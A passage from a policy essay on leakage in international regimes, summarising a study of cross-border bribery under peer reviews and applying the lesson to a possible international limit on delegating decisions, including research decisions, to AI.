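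Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, tested the idea worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases of cross-border bribery from 2000 to 2019. More than half had first emerged in the firm's home country, where active prosecution can make firms look more corrupt than they are, so they used only the 658 that had first emerged elsewhere. They then compared countries that had entered the third round of reviews with those that had not. Six years after entry, the difference between the two groups had shifted by about one case per country per year in favour of those that had entered. These countries had previously averaged only 0.74 cases a year, so even an end to all bribery by their firms could not explain the whole shift, and firms from the other countries must have been bribing more.

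To separate the two effects, Crippa and colleagues measured how much members' firms competed with outsiders in each foreign market. They counted competition as strong when members and outsiders exported similar goods and outsiders supplied a large share of the market's imports. Where competition was weak, outsiders had no gap to fill, so any change should reflect members' restraint alone. The table converts their estimates into cases a year per 10,000 country pairs, where each pair is a firm's home country and a country where it might bribe.

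| Competition from outsiders | Total change in the gap | Fewer bribes by members' firms | More bribes by outsiders' firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Middle third | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Highest third | 20 | 7 | 13 |

In the most competitive markets, outsiders added nearly twice as many bribes as members' firms gave up. The exact ratio is uncertain. Crippa and colleagues round the 20 heavily, so the 13 could be anything from about 8 to 18. They also assume that members' firms cut back equally everywhere. If those firms cut back more where competition was stronger, perhaps because angry rivals were watching them there, the table attributes too much to outsiders. The general pattern is more convincing, because the gap clearly grew with competition and a theory written beforehand had predicted that it would.

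The study is also relevant to the argument about penalties. Members pursued 259 foreign bribery cases in the five years before 2010 and 641 in the five years from 2010. The previous round of reviews, before this increase, had no discernible effect on bribery. Firms apparently changed their behaviour when reviews came with a greater risk of punishment.

Delegation would probably leak in the same uneven way. A benefits office with slow caseworkers doesn't lose claims to a foreign office, but a delivery platform that pays people to review every closed account could lose business to a foreign platform that doesn't. Just as the bribers used subcontractors, a bank could buy its loan decisions from a scoring company in a country outside the agreement, so reviewers would need to ask about the decisions firms buy as well as those they make.

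Leakage also gives members less reason to keep the limit. In the earlier case of countries A and B, where breaking the limit gives only a small advantage, suppose laboratories in a third country take one point from each of them whenever both hold back. Even if A trusts B completely, it then gets 3 whether it keeps the limit or breaks it, and if it has any doubt about B, it does better by breaking it. Something like this happened with bribery in February 2025, when the Trump administration paused enforcement of the American law against bribing foreign officials because it thought the law put American firms at a disadvantage. It resumed enforcement that June under narrower guidelines.

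The disadvantage may be smaller than firms claim. In a separate study of foreign investment, Crippa found that shared anti-bribery rules changed competition in ways that did not necessarily harm the firms they covered. Customers might likewise prefer a bank where they can talk to a person.

An agreement can also reach countries that haven't joined. The FATF has only about 40 members, but it and its regional partners review some 200 countries and territories, and any of them can end up on the lists. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in the chemicals it controls with countries outside it, which gave them a strong reason to join. The number of countries an agreement on delegation needs depends on which decisions it covers. Almost any country could host a scoring company or a delivery platform. Only a few have leading AI laboratories, so a limit on handing research decisions to AI would need few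 members, but the absence of even one of those countries would seriously weaken it.
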